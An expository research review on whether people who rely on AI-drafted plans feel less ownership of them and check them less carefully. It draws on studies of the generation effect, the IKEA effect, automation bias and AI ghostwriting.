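# Whether relying on AI-drafted plans weakens human ownership and scrutiny of them

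## What it means to own and to check a plan that an AI drafted

A goal, plan or decision is AI-drafted if an AI wrote its first complete version, whatever a person does with it afterwards. It is self-authored if that version came from the person who will carry it out or answer for it. Psychologists have long found that people remember and value what they produce themselves, so someone who receives a finished plan may care less about it, know it less well and miss more of its faults. This could affect safety as well as motivation, since many organisations count on a person's approval to catch an AI's mistakes.

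Suppose a manager has to move a company's customer records to a new software supplier. The manager describes the job to a chatbot in two sentences and gets back a twelve-week plan with milestones, a budget and a list of risks. The plan reads well, and the manager changes one date, approves it and sends it to the team. In week seven the team discovers that the plan leaves no time to test the transfer before the old contract runs out.

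Did the manager "own" that plan? Everyday speech lets the word cover at least four things, and the research measures them separately.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine". The organisational researcher Jon Pierce treats it as a state of mind that doesn't require legal ownership. It can attach to a work project as readily as to a job or a firm, as *The Relationship Between Employment Equity Perceptions and Psychological Ownership* recounts. *Development of a Japanese version of the Psychological Ownership Scale* gives the example of an office desk, which feels like one's own although the employer owns it. The manager's name on a plan's cover page is declared authorship, which doesn't show whether the manager feels that the plan is theirs.

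Commitment is determination to pursue the plan. It can exist without ownership, for instance if a manager's bonus depends on meeting the deadline. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on personal goals that an AI wrote for people, measured ownership with the survey item "I feel like these are my goals" and commitment with "I am strongly committed to achieving this goal." Researchers can also measure commitment by what people later do.

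Understanding a plan means knowing what it requires and why it takes the form it does, including which alternatives were dropped. A plan can seem clear to a reader who could not repair it if one step failed.

Scrutiny means checking the plan for faults. It can be measured by the errors people find, the changes they make and the plans they rightly reject. The manager's case suggests some caution about counting changes, because the manager moved a date without finding anything wrong with the plan.

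An outside auditor may scrutinise a client's plan better than anyone in the client's organisation, despite feeling no ownership of it and having no commitment to carrying it out. So if people feel less ownership of a plan, that does not by itself prove that they check it less, and each step in the argument from one to the other needs its own evidence.

### Four ways of writing a plan with an AI

The manager's way of working is at one end of a range of approaches, listed below from most human contribution to least.

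| Way of working | What the manager would do | Author of the first complete version |
|---|---|---|
| The person writes alone | Work out the steps and write them down | The manager |
| The person writes and the AI comments | Write the plan, then ask the AI what is missing | The manager |
| The AI drafts and the person edits | Ask for a plan, then rework its steps, dates and risks | The AI |
| The AI drafts and the person approves | Ask for a plan, read it and accept it | The AI |

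The boundary between editing and approving is blurry, and the manager who moved one date is roughly at that boundary. The boundary between writing and editing matters more, because the first complete draft settles which steps the plan includes, and an editor mostly reacts to what is on the page. The manager's draft had no line about a test period to react to. Chi and colleagues also separate writing from editing, but for a psychological reason. They name three routes to ownership (putting oneself into a thing, knowing it intimately and having control over it) and argue that all three depend on writing the first draft. Participants in their experiment either wrote their own goals or retyped the AI's goals word for word, so the experiment did not test editing.

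*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces engineers' older scales for dividing work between people and machines back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea machines. More recently, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with software tools, by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A user acting as a collaborator can edit the agent's draft plan directly, deleting steps or taking some over, whereas a consultant can only describe the changes they want, and the agent then rewrites the plan.

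Scales of this kind measure how much the system does without its user, not who wrote the plan. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent at the second-lowest of their five levels already produces the first draft. A system can therefore score low on autonomy and still give its user an AI-drafted plan every time.

### Where AI-drafted plans are now common

Personal goal tools are one place where AI drafts plans. Chi and colleagues list the productivity programs Notion AI and Motion and the coaching products BetterUp and Rocky.ai among tools that now generate plans or word goals for users.

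Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, written for the polling firm Gallup, reported that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. Of those users, 51% used it for writing and editing, the most common use. Among people who used AI at least a few times a week, 21% used it for task, scheduling or project management, compared with 9% of less frequent users. These figures do not separate people who asked AI for a first draft from people who asked it for comments on their own draft.

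Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from the website of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using an automated classifier that sorted them without exposing individual chats. Of the conversations that the classifier could rate for stakes, 56% were "consequential" or higher, meaning roughly that errors would reach outsiders, be hard to undo or cost a lot. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, but this measures who steers the conversation, and a person can steer one in which the AI writes every first draft. In 41% of conversations, the user asked for the whole output at once, the lowest rating on the scale for breaking work into parts. For slide decks, the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 58.7% of cases.

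At every level of stakes, people most often adapted the AI's output significantly. They used it unchanged in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13% of the highest. But significant adaptation peaked at 60% in the consequential tier and dropped to 52% in the high-stakes tier, where requests for explanation rose to 21%. Shao and colleagues interpret this shift at one point as closer scrutiny and at another as a possible weakening of human oversight where it matters most. Chat records probably cannot settle the question, because asking for an explanation builds understanding but may not help anyone find a fault.

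Surveys are even weaker evidence. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 86% of the 20,000 AI-using knowledge workers surveyed said they treat its output as a starting point and "stay responsible for the thinking". The manager with the twelve-week plan could sincerely have said the same.

Agents that show a plan before acting are the newest case. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe this design as increasingly common, and they tested prompts that make people question such a plan before accepting its results. xAI's *Plan Mode*, the documentation for a coding agent, describes one example. The agent reads the existing code and drafts a plan, and it can edit only the plan file until the user approves. The user can comment on single lines, request changes, or approve the plan with one keystroke. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a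 training lesson, recommends a similar routine, in which Claude writes a plan and the engineer corrects it before any code is written.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 coding sessions and separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. But a user can make most of the decisions in a session without reading the agent's plan carefully, so these figures don't show how well people check plans.

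### Two rival predictions about checking

Suppose that AI drafting does weaken the feeling of ownership. Two opposite things might then happen to scrutiny.

The less-care prediction is that people who did not write a plan care less about it and therefore check it less. Research on ownership gives this some support. *Development of a Japanese version of the Psychological Ownership Scale* reports that employees who feel that a company is "theirs" tend to be more committed to it and to do more than their job requires. *Perceived sustainability authenticity as a place-based psychological cue*, a study of hotel guests, includes concern and felt responsibility in its description of ownership. However, these studies concern companies and hotels rather than project plans, and extra effort does not always go into looking for faults.

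Research on automation gives a second reason, independent of ownership, to expect weak checking. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, both known from aviation and similar settings before current AI tools: people overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on advice that is wrong. Overlooking the missing test period is an example of the first form. The result is overreliance, the acceptance of wrong AI output, which an observer can count. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), definitions across several disciplines agree that overreliance is typically unintentional.

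People may be especially likely to accept plans uncritically. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a reviewer must judge whether the whole approach is right, which is harder than verifying a single answer, and that people can accept a plan without scrutiny because it is coherent. They also cite Lee and colleagues, who found that people with more confidence in AI put less effort into critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities kept up their scrutiny. That finding is a correlation, and it would look the same if careful people trusted AI less to begin with.

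The opposite prediction is that people will check an AI's plan more critically than their own. Writers have reasons to go easy on their own work, because they spent effort on it and their reputation depends on it. They also know what they meant, so they may not notice what they left out. Chi and colleagues report earlier research on self-assembled products which found that effort raises the value people place on a thing, whatever its quality. If the same is true of plans, people will overrate their own bad plans as well as their good ones. A manager who feels no attachment to the AI's plan has less reason to defend it. Distrust of machines might make the manager even more critical, since some people ignore even accurate recommendations from an algorithm, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

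But harsher judgment is not necessarily better judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets the standard that people should be able to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this standard, rejecting correct advice is also a failure, called underreliance. If ten of fifty plans are seriously flawed, a suspicious reviewer who rejects half of the fifty at random will, on average, stop five bad plans and lose twenty good ones. Someone who counted only the bad plans rejected would score this reviewer above one who read every plan, found four of the ten flawed ones and kept all the good ones.

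Both predictions could be partly right. A detached reviewer may be more willing to reject a plan but, having never worked through the problem, less able to see what is missing from it. Experiments can distinguish these effects only if they measure willingness to criticise separately from success in finding faults.

### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that assign people to treatments at random. *It's the Effect Size, Stupid* (Coe, 2002) describes a simple one. It randomly assigned half of 38 children to hear a story and answer questions about it at nine in the morning, and the other half to do so at three in the afternoon. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the hour. Without it, comparisons easily mislead. For example, managers who choose AI drafts might check less because they were already busier.

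Preregistration means that researchers record their predictions and methods before they see the data, which keeps failed predictions visible. Chi and colleagues preregistered the prediction that people would be at least as confident of achieving AI-written goals as goals they wrote themselves, but found that people were less confident of achieving the AI-written ones.

Cohen's d expresses the size of a difference between two groups. It is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

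d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The afternoon children averaged 17.9 correct answers out of 20 and the morning children 15.2, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so d is 2.7 / 3.3, or about 0.8. Coe converts d into percentages, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. At d = 0.2, the average member of the higher group scores above 58% of the lower group, and a randomly chosen member of the higher group outscores a randomly chosen member of the lower group 56% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. At d = 1.2, the figures are 88% and 80%.

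Research on AI drafting has found both small and large effects. Chi and colleagues cite earlier work on AI ghostwriting that found a drop in ownership of about d = 0.21, and their own study found a gap in commitment of d = 1.19. *Benchmarks*, a teaching text on effect sizes, calls 0.2 "small" and 1.20 "very large", a size that is very rare in experimental social psychology. Neither these labels nor statistical significance is a good guide to practical importance. Significance means only that chance alone would seldom produce a difference as large as the one observed, and with enough participants, even a trivial difference will be significant.

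Mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Ownership mediates the effect of authorship on action if authorship changes ownership and ownership in turn changes action. The analyst estimates how much authorship shifts ownership (a) and how strongly ownership predicts action among people with the same kind of authorship (b). The product a × b is the indirect effect, and whatever authorship does by other routes is the direct effect. In the goals experiment, the indirect effect was 0.41 and the direct effect 0.84 on the scale of the statistical model, so ownership accounted for about a third of the total effect (32% by the published figure).

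That third is weaker evidence than it seems, because who wrote the goals was randomly assigned but feelings of ownership were not. If the AI happened to suggest a goal that a participant already wanted badly, that participant would report more ownership and also act more, even if ownership had no effect on action. The estimate of b would then wrongly include that extra action as an effect of ownership.

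Chi and colleagues consider the causal direction unambiguous because they measured ownership two weeks before they asked about action. The timing does rule out the later action as a cause of the earlier feeling, but something else could have caused both. A stronger test would give everyone the same goals and randomly vary only how strongly people feel the goals are theirs. This is hard to arrange because most ways of raising ownership also make people think longer about the plan.

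## Why people remember and value what they make themselves

The concern about AI-drafted plans rests on older findings from two fields. Memory researchers compared how well people remembered words they came up with themselves and words they only read. Consumer researchers compared what people would pay for things they had built or designed and for ready-made ones. These experiments involved no AI and no plans, so how far they apply to AI-drafted plans depends on exactly what people did in them.

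### The generation effect

The generation effect is the tendency to remember material better after producing it than after only reading it. Slamecka and Graf (1978) named it in *The Generation Effect*. They could find little solid existing evidence for the popular belief in learning by doing. Many earlier comparisons let people make up their own words, and people may pick words that are easy to remember anyway. Slamecka and Graf therefore made sure that those who produced the words and those who read them ended up with the same ones.

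In their first experiment, 24 psychology students each worked through 100 index cards. In the read condition, a card showed a complete pair, such as "rapid–fast". In the generate condition, it showed "rapid–f", and the student was told the rule for that batch, in this case synonyms, and had to come up with "fast". Other batches used opposites, rhymes, categories and loose associations. Everyone said both words aloud once. Afterwards, the students circled the one word in each set of three that had been on the cards. Those who had generated the words recognised more of them and felt surer of their answers, whichever rule they had used.

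Four more experiments produced the same result with other kinds of tests. In the last one, students saw one word of each pair and had to recall the other. Over five rounds, they recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of those they had read.

Slamecka and Graf also tested memory for the cue, the word printed in full on every card. In their third experiment, generating the second word of a pair did not improve students' recognition of the first, although they had to use the first word to find the second. The fifth experiment, which tested recall instead, was inconclusive on this point. By analogy, a manager who rewrites one milestone in an AI's plan may remember that milestone well but the rest of the plan no better than any other reader.

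### How large the effect is, and when it fails

*The generation effect* (Bertsch and colleagues, 2007), a review of 445 results from 86 studies, found that generating material rather than reading it improved memory by 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who generated the material would outscore about 66% of those who read it. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) pooled 126 articles and estimated that people remembered 58% of what they generated and 48% of what they read. Larger studies tended to find smaller benefits, perhaps because journals had not published some small studies that found none. Extrapolating to a study of unlimited size reduces the gap from 10 percentage points to 8.

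The gap also depends on the experiment's design. It was 14 points when the same people generated some items and read others, and 7 when separate groups did each. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) had already warned that giving people both tasks inflates the effect, partly because they may pay more attention to the items they generate. An office where AI drafts nearly every plan looks more like the separate-groups design, because people there have few plans of their own to draw their attention away from the AI's. So 7 points is probably the fairer figure to use for such an office.

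The effect sometimes disappears or even reverses. McCurdy and colleagues found none for meaningless letter strings. Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007) point out that it extends to trivia questions and mathematical problems, but they also cite experiments in which McNamara and Healy found no advantage for arithmetic problems under some conditions. Mulligan and Peterson (2015), whose work McCurdy and colleagues discuss, found that people who had read words did better on an immediate free recall test than people who had generated them. Two days later, the readers had forgotten more and the generators were slightly ahead.

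The memory advantage of generating material over reading it generally seems to grow with delay. In the pooled data, it was 10 points on immediate tests and 16 on tests more than a day later, which is relevant to a plan that people have to act on weeks later. Freedom matters too. On free-recall tests, people remembered 48% of the words they had generated under loose instructions, but only 30% when a rule, a cue and some of the letters all but dictated the answer. Writing a plan is a very loose task by this standard. Readers who knew that a test was coming did somewhat better than readers who didn't, while generators did equally well either way, so someone who reads an AI's plan in order to remember it can make up part of the difference.

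Of the materials studied in this literature, a passage of text is the most similar to a plan. Schindler (2023) meta-analyzed experiments in which learners produced part of a text's content themselves instead of just reading it. The average benefit was 0.41 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g, which is similar to Cohen's d), about what Bertsch and colleagues found for all materials. Extra time spent on the task did not explain the benefit.

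### Effort, distinctiveness and links between items

The evidence from easy and hard tasks doesn't support the intuitive explanation that people remember words they produce better than words they read because producing them takes more effort. If effort were the reason, harder tasks should help memory more. In the experiments that varied difficulty, McCurdy and colleagues found a benefit of 18 points for easy tasks and 17 for hard ones. The comparison isn't conclusive, because every study defined difficulty in its own way.

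The best-supported explanation combines distinctiveness with links between items. To get from "rapid–f" to "fast", a student has to search for a particular word and think about its meaning and spelling, which makes that word easier to tell from others later. The student also has to relate the word to its cue, and may notice how the answers on different cards relate to each other. Recognition tests depend mainly on distinctiveness, while cued recall depends on the link between the two words of a pair, and free recall depends on links across the whole list. Hirshman and Bjork found that no single mechanism could explain their results across cued and free recall, and concluded that both distinctiveness and links were at work. McCurdy and colleagues found a benefit of 14 points for recognition, 13 for cued recall and just under 10 for free recall.

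The benefit was thus smallest where links across the list matter most. That could be a problem for plans, because many of their faults, like the manager's missing test period, lie in how the steps fit together. But the word experiments may understate what a planner gains here, because most word tasks give people no reason to connect one card with the next, whereas writing a twelve-week schedule requires deciding which steps must come before others.

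If this account is right, what a person had to work out matters more than how many hours they spent. A manager could spend an afternoon rewording requests to a chatbot without ever thinking through the order of the plan's steps.

### The IKEA effect

People also put a higher price on things they helped to make. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) named this tendency after the Swedish firm that sells furniture for customers to assemble. They gave each of 52 students a plain black storage box. Some students assembled it from the instructions, while others got it ready-made and could inspect it. Everyone then bid real money for the box, and the researchers drew a price at random. Students who had bid at least that much bought the box at the drawn price. Because a bid couldn't change the price a student paid, it made sense for students to bid what the box was worth to them.

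Builders bid 78 cents on average, 63% more than non-builders, who bid 48 cents. The difference only just reached statistical significance, but builders also reported liking the box considerably more.

A second experiment compared how much makers and outsiders valued origami. Students folded paper frogs and cranes and bid an average of 23 cents for their own. Other students, who did not know what the makers had bid, offered 5 cents for the same pieces. A third group offered 27 cents for pieces that experienced folders had made. To test whether the makers simply wanted a souvenir, Norton and colleagues asked another 14 students to fold cranes, bid for them and guess what the average student would bid. They bid 19 cents and guessed 21, so they seem to have believed that other people would value their cranes as highly as they did.

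The effect depended on finishing the job. In the third set-up, pairs of students received small Lego sets and bid on both their own set and their partner's:

| What the student did | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it assembled | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who built their set and left it whole bid significantly more for their own than for their partner's. Those who took theirs apart had handled the pieces longer and done more work, which counts against the idea that contact or effort alone creates the value. But builders also bid more for their partner's set than students with ready-made sets did, so some of the increase may have come from a general liking for Lego rather than from the set being their own.

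In the last experiment, 39 students worked on storage boxes, and some had to stop two steps before the end. Those students bid 59 cents, against $1.46 for students who finished, even though they could have finished with little effort. This experiment had no group with ready-made boxes, so we can't tell whether unfinished work adds a little value or none.

Norton and colleagues attribute the effect to effort combined with the satisfaction of completing something. They add that when several people contribute to one project, each may feel less ownership of it. They were thinking of open-source software and did not test the idea, but it might also apply to someone who starts a plan and lets an AI complete it.

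### The "I designed it myself" effect

Designing a product is closer to planning than assembling a storage box is, because the assembler has nothing to decide. Consumer researchers have studied design through websites where customers design a product that a firm then makes. Schreier (2006), in *The value increment of mass-customized products*, found that people would pay on average more than twice as much for phone covers, T-shirts and scarves they had designed as for standard ones. Part of the premium surely came from getting a product that suited them better. Schreier suggested that another part might come from "pride of authorship".

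Franke, Schreier and Kaiser (2010), in *The "I Designed It Myself" Effect in Mass Customization*, tested whether people value a product more because they designed it themselves. Business students all bid for a T-shirt with the same design. One group simply bid for the shirt, offering €4.75 on average. A second group first spent about 23 minutes reproducing the design with an online tool, then bid an average of €6.85 for the shirt "you designed". A third group did the same work but bid for the ready-made version, offering an average of €5.26. Because the third group bid only slightly more than the first, familiarity with the design and a good mood after the task can't explain much of the second group's higher bids. Those students bid more because they believed the shirt was their own work.

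It is surprising that copying was enough to create attachment, because in Chi and colleagues' study, participants who retyped an AI's goals ended up less attached to them than people who wrote their own. Both results can be true if copying creates more attachment than doing nothing but less than writing.

Franke and colleagues repeated the T-shirt result with 129 students and two designs, one attractive and one mediocre. Reproducing the design raised bids from €5.35 to €10.25 for the attractive one and from €5.24 to €7.18 for the mediocre one. The effect was stronger when people liked the result, but they also bid more for a design they had copied and did not much like.

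Another experiment let students design their own skis or choose among 28 professional designs. Students who designed their own bid €74 to have the design printed, while those who chose one bid €46. Feelings of accomplishment and a better fit with personal taste statistically accounted for the difference, but how tiring or slow students found the task did not. However, students answered the questions about those feelings only after bidding, and offering a high price may have made them feel prouder.

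The experiment most relevant to AI drafting varied how much of the design people did. Sixty-six students designed a wristwatch. Half of them picked from fixed lists of colours, faces and numerals, which allowed 4,320 combinations. The other half could also upload pictures and draw freely. The students with more freedom felt that they had contributed more, and they bid €30 for their watches, compared with €19 in the other group. The difference remained significant after Franke and colleagues controlled for how well the watch suited each person. Based on their studies, they warned that a tool that asks customers for their preferences and then does the designing may save effort but leave them without the feeling of having created anything. Asking a chatbot for a plan is a similar process, although none of their experiments tested a tool that worked that way.

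Different research groups studied the IKEA effect and the self-design effect, using different products, and their results were compatible. Each group also reproduced its main finding within its own paper. Participants were mostly students, and the sums of money were usually small. Norton and colleagues consider it an open question how large the effect is for expensive things.

### Three routes to ownership

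*The State of Psychological Ownership* (Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, 2003) offers a general theory of why making something might change how people feel about it. It traces the feeling that something is "mine" to three needs: to be effective in the world, to express who one is, and to have a place of one's own. The need to be effective matches the satisfaction that both Norton and colleagues and Franke and colleagues describe.

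The theory also includes the three routes to ownership that Chi and colleagues name. Control is the ability to use, change or dispose of a thing. Intimate knowledge comes from close acquaintance, as a gardener comes to know a garden. Investment of self is the time, ideas and skill a person puts into something. Pierce and colleagues call creating a thing "the most obvious and perhaps the most powerful means" of investing oneself in it. They also expect such investment to take time, so it is surprising that using a T-shirt tool for 23 minutes had any effect.

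The theory's proponents called for experiments, and researchers have since tested parts of it. *Antecedents and Consequences of Collective Psychological Ownership* describes measures of all three routes to a sense of ownership over what teams produce together, and validates them with samples of 210 and 140 team workers. In a related thesis, Goncalves found that a shared sense of ownership linked investment and intimate knowledge to outcomes such as members' ratings of their team's effectiveness. At the level of individual members, the thesis reports the same link for investment and knowledge but not for control.

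The four ways of drafting a plan open these routes to different degrees. The entries below are deductions from the theory, not measurements.

| Way of working | Control | Intimate knowledge | Investment of self |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person writes alone | Chooses every step | Knows the steps and the options they dropped | Ideas and judgement throughout |
| The person writes and the AI comments | Chooses every step and which comments to accept | The same, plus whatever the comments bring up | Nearly the same |
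| The AI drafts and the person edits | Can change anything, but starts from the AI's structure | Good for the reworked parts, thin elsewhere | Mostly in the reworked parts |
| The AI drafts and the person approves | Can accept or refuse | Whatever one reading provides | The request and the reading |

A person who writes a plan and uses an AI only to comment on it loses very little by any of these routes, and may gain knowledge. If the manager had written the plan and then asked the AI what was missing, a comment about the test period would have taught them something about a plan they already knew.

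Editing is harder to classify because an editor has as much formal control as an author, and could delete the whole draft, but can use that control only on what they notice. How much editors know about the draft and invest in it depends on how much of it they rework, so someone who edits heavily may end up close to an author in both.

People who only approve a plan can come to feel ownership of it mainly through control, and approval gives them only coarse control. A manager who can veto a plan, and has vetoed others, might well still feel that the approved one is theirs. But if Goncalves' result also holds for plans, control adds less to the feeling of ownership than the other two routes do.

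People can also come to feel ownership of a plan after the draft is finished. The manager's team will work with the plan for twelve weeks, learn its details and fix problems as they arise, and by the end they may feel that it is theirs, whoever wrote it. That feeling helps them carry out the plan, but it comes too late for the check that is supposed to happen before work starts.

### From word lists and boxes to plans

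None of this shows that people check AI-drafted plans badly. A student in a memory experiment spends a few seconds on a word that has one right answer and usually takes the test soon afterwards without the cards, whereas a manager can reopen the plan at any time. Better memory is therefore useful mainly for what the document leaves out, such as why the transfer comes before the training or which cheaper supplier somebody ruled out. Researchers would need to run experiments with goals even to learn whether people recall them less well when an AI wrote them.

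Remembering a plan is different from knowing what is wrong with it. People remember better what they produce themselves, including their mistakes. A manager who forgets to include a test period will accurately remember a plan without one. Feedback can correct such mistakes. McCurdy and colleagues cite work by Metcalfe and Kornell in which students who first produced a wrong answer and then saw the right one learned more than students who had only read the right one. That favours writing a plan before asking the AI for comments, provided the comments are right.

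The experiments on value give even less reason to expect authors to be good judges of their own plans. People who folded paper frogs and cranes priced them far above what outsiders would pay, and students in the study by Franke and colleagues paid extra even for a mediocre design of their own. These results fit the prediction that authors will overrate their own plans, much as people may be less critical of their own arguments.

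However, the bids can't rule out the rival prediction that people check a plan more carefully when they feel it is theirs. To test that, Norton and colleagues would have had to hide a defect, such as a missing screw, in some of the boxes and count how many builders and non-builders found it.

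## How AI drafting changes the feeling that a text is one's own

The experiments with boxes and T-shirts suggest that people will feel little ownership of a text that an AI wrote for them, and more if they contribute more. Since 2022, researchers have tested this directly, mostly with short texts such as postcards, stories and work emails.

### The AI ghostwriter effect

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and publish them on a website. Each person wrote one postcard alone. For another, they could change up to 30 words of a draft by the language model GPT-3. They chose one from three that the AI had finished, and were given one that they could not change. Afterwards, they answered "To whom should this text belong?" for each postcard by marking a point on a line from "me" to "AI".

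When rating ownership, people placed all three kinds of AI postcard closer to the AI than the postcard they had written themselves. But for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI in the website's author field, where they could type anything. Most signed with their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people treat the AI as the owner of a text but still present themselves as its author.

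Editing a draft made people feel more in control than choosing or receiving a postcard did, but it did not significantly raise their sense of ownership. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest increase. Changing 30 words in a text of 100 or 200 is also light editing, similar to the manager moving one date in a twelve-week plan.

In a larger, preregistered experiment with 96 people, Draxler and colleagues compared AI and human ghostwriters. They told participants that an AI had written one postcard and a person called Sasha another, although GPT-3 had written both. Participants then chose one or more authors for each postcard from a list that included the ghostwriter. Of the 96, 71 credited the AI for the postcard attributed to it, and 79 credited Sasha for the other. The share crediting the AI was about three-quarters, up from about a fifth in the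 first experiment, which suggests that many people in that experiment hadn't thought of naming software as an author and weren't hiding its role. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so the list may not explain the whole rise. Even so, a quarter of participants left the AI out although it was on the list, and how much ownership people felt only weakly predicted whether they credited it (a correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match).

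Participants felt slightly less ownership of Sasha's postcard than of the AI's (d = 0.21), perhaps because many thought of the AI as a tool. Chi and colleagues cite a drop of the same size as the ownership people lose when AI ghostwrites for them. If they took that figure from this experiment, it is the wrong one, because it compares two ghostwriters and doesn't measure how much ownership people lose by not writing. That loss was large in the first experiment. The way people produced a postcard accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in their ownership ratings, after allowing for stable differences between people.

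### Longer prompts restore some ownership

Someone who uses a chatbot still writes the prompt. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, tested whether people feel more ownership of the resulting text when they write longer prompts. In their first experiment, 31 people each produced four stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. They wrote one story themselves and had the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo write the other three from prompts of different lengths. A second experiment with 34 new people used even longer prompts. The ownership score is the average of four ratings from 1 to 7, covering personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection.

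| What the person wrote | Ownership, first experiment | Ownership, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt of at least 3 words | 1.80 | not tested |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | not tested |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| A prompt of 175–200 words | not tested | 4.70 |
| A prompt of 200–250 words | not tested | 4.54 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 6.19 |

Most of the gain in ownership came between the shortest prompts and those of 50 to 100 words. Past 150 words, extra length made no difference, and ownership remained about a point and a half below its level for stories people wrote themselves.

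The extra words probably helped because people used them to add details of the plot. Of the 62 prompts in the two longer conditions of the first experiment, 58 contained such details and only four contained nothing but instructions. One participant described a grandfather who sits in a rocking chair on the porch, tells his granddaughter a story and then goes into the house, which left the AI to fill in the sentences. Nobody in these experiments wrote a plan, but by the same logic, a manager who tells a chatbot which steps a plan needs and in what order should feel more ownership of the result than one who writes just as much about its tone and layout.

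The remaining gap in ownership is harder to explain. In the first experiment, people who wrote the longest prompts produced about 160 words, compared with 171 for a whole story, and found the work about as mentally demanding, but they felt much less ownership. This may be because the AI changed what they had written. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, the long prompts scored 0.59 against the finished stories. Joshi and Vogel suggest that ownership may have levelled off in the second experiment because longer prompts no longer made the stories more similar to what people had written. Or merely knowing that an AI produced the final version may lower ownership, just as students bid more for a T-shirt when they believed it was their own work. Researchers could separate the two explanations by returning people's own stories unchanged but telling them that an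 AI had rewritten the text.

Few people will write 150 words to a chatbot unless forced to. In a third experiment, with 156 people, Joshi and Vogel made anyone with a short prompt hold down the submit button for up to 20 or 60 seconds. The average prompt grew from about 35 words to about 75, though many people preferred to hold the button rather than write more. Joshi and Vogel did not test whether the longer prompts also increased people's sense of ownership of the stories.

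### Copying from an AI and working with one

Both of these early studies had small groups of people do personal or creative writing. Yidan Yin of Penn State and three colleagues at the University of Southern California studied tasks closer to office work, as Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports. About 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did writing tasks like those in their jobs. For the first task, one group wrote without AI, a second used AI to develop their own ideas, and a third copied and pasted the AI's answer. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

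After the first task, people who had copied reported nearly 20% less ownership than people who had written alone. Their sense of meaning in the work and their self-efficacy, or confidence that they could do such a task without AI, were each nearly 10% lower. People who had worked on their own ideas with the AI did not differ meaningfully from those who wrote alone. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had about 90 people, which is enough to detect a moderate loss but not a small one.

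The losses in self-efficacy and meaning persisted after the second task, which everyone wrote themselves. This suggests that copying does more than make people report honestly that they contributed little. Penn State doesn't list loss of ownership among the lasting effects, which makes sense because the second text was the participants' own work. But "lasting" here means a few minutes, and the whole experiment took only 20 to 30, so it can't show how people feel about their abilities after a month of copying or a month without it.

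People who copied also rated their enjoyment and their satisfaction with the result up to 29% higher than people who wrote by hand did. When the copiers had to write for themselves again, their satisfaction with the outcome fell to 21% below that of people who had written by hand both times. So a manager's satisfaction with an AI-drafted plan is a poor sign of whether they feel it is theirs.

*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) found that people felt less ownership of a text even when they collaborated actively with an AI that supplied only one sentence at a time. In the study, 176 people wrote three professional texts of at least 200 words each. They wrote an email without AI. For a project proposal, they could request a suggested next sentence, then accept or ignore it. For a cover letter, the suggestions came from "Emma", presented as a style and tone coach. Accepted suggestions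 made up roughly 30% of the proposal and cover letter. On a seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter, so calling the AI a coach did little, if anything, to protect ownership.

Part of that loss might come from the kind of text, because every participant wrote the email alone and the proposal and cover letter with AI. A proposal may feel less personal than an email, but that is less likely to explain the loss for the cover letter, in which people write about themselves. The contrast with the Penn State experiment may instead depend on where the ideas came from. In that experiment, collaborators used the AI to develop their own ideas, whereas Zhang and colleagues' software proposed what to say next. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of help on the same task.

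Evidence from outside these experiments fits the same pattern but is weaker. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Letting AI Do Your Work Erodes Your Confidence* reports on 1,923 workers in the US and Canada who used AI for tasks such as planning a salary negotiation, which is closer to real planning than writing a postcard is. Those who accepted the AI's answers with little or no change felt less ownership of their ideas, and those who edited, questioned or rejected its suggestions were more confident in their reasoning. However, the workers chose how much to edit, and confident people may edit more. *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* reports that, in interviews and other accounts of AI-assisted learning, students described keeping a sense of ownership when they set the goals, evaluated and revised the AI's output, and could explain the finished work.

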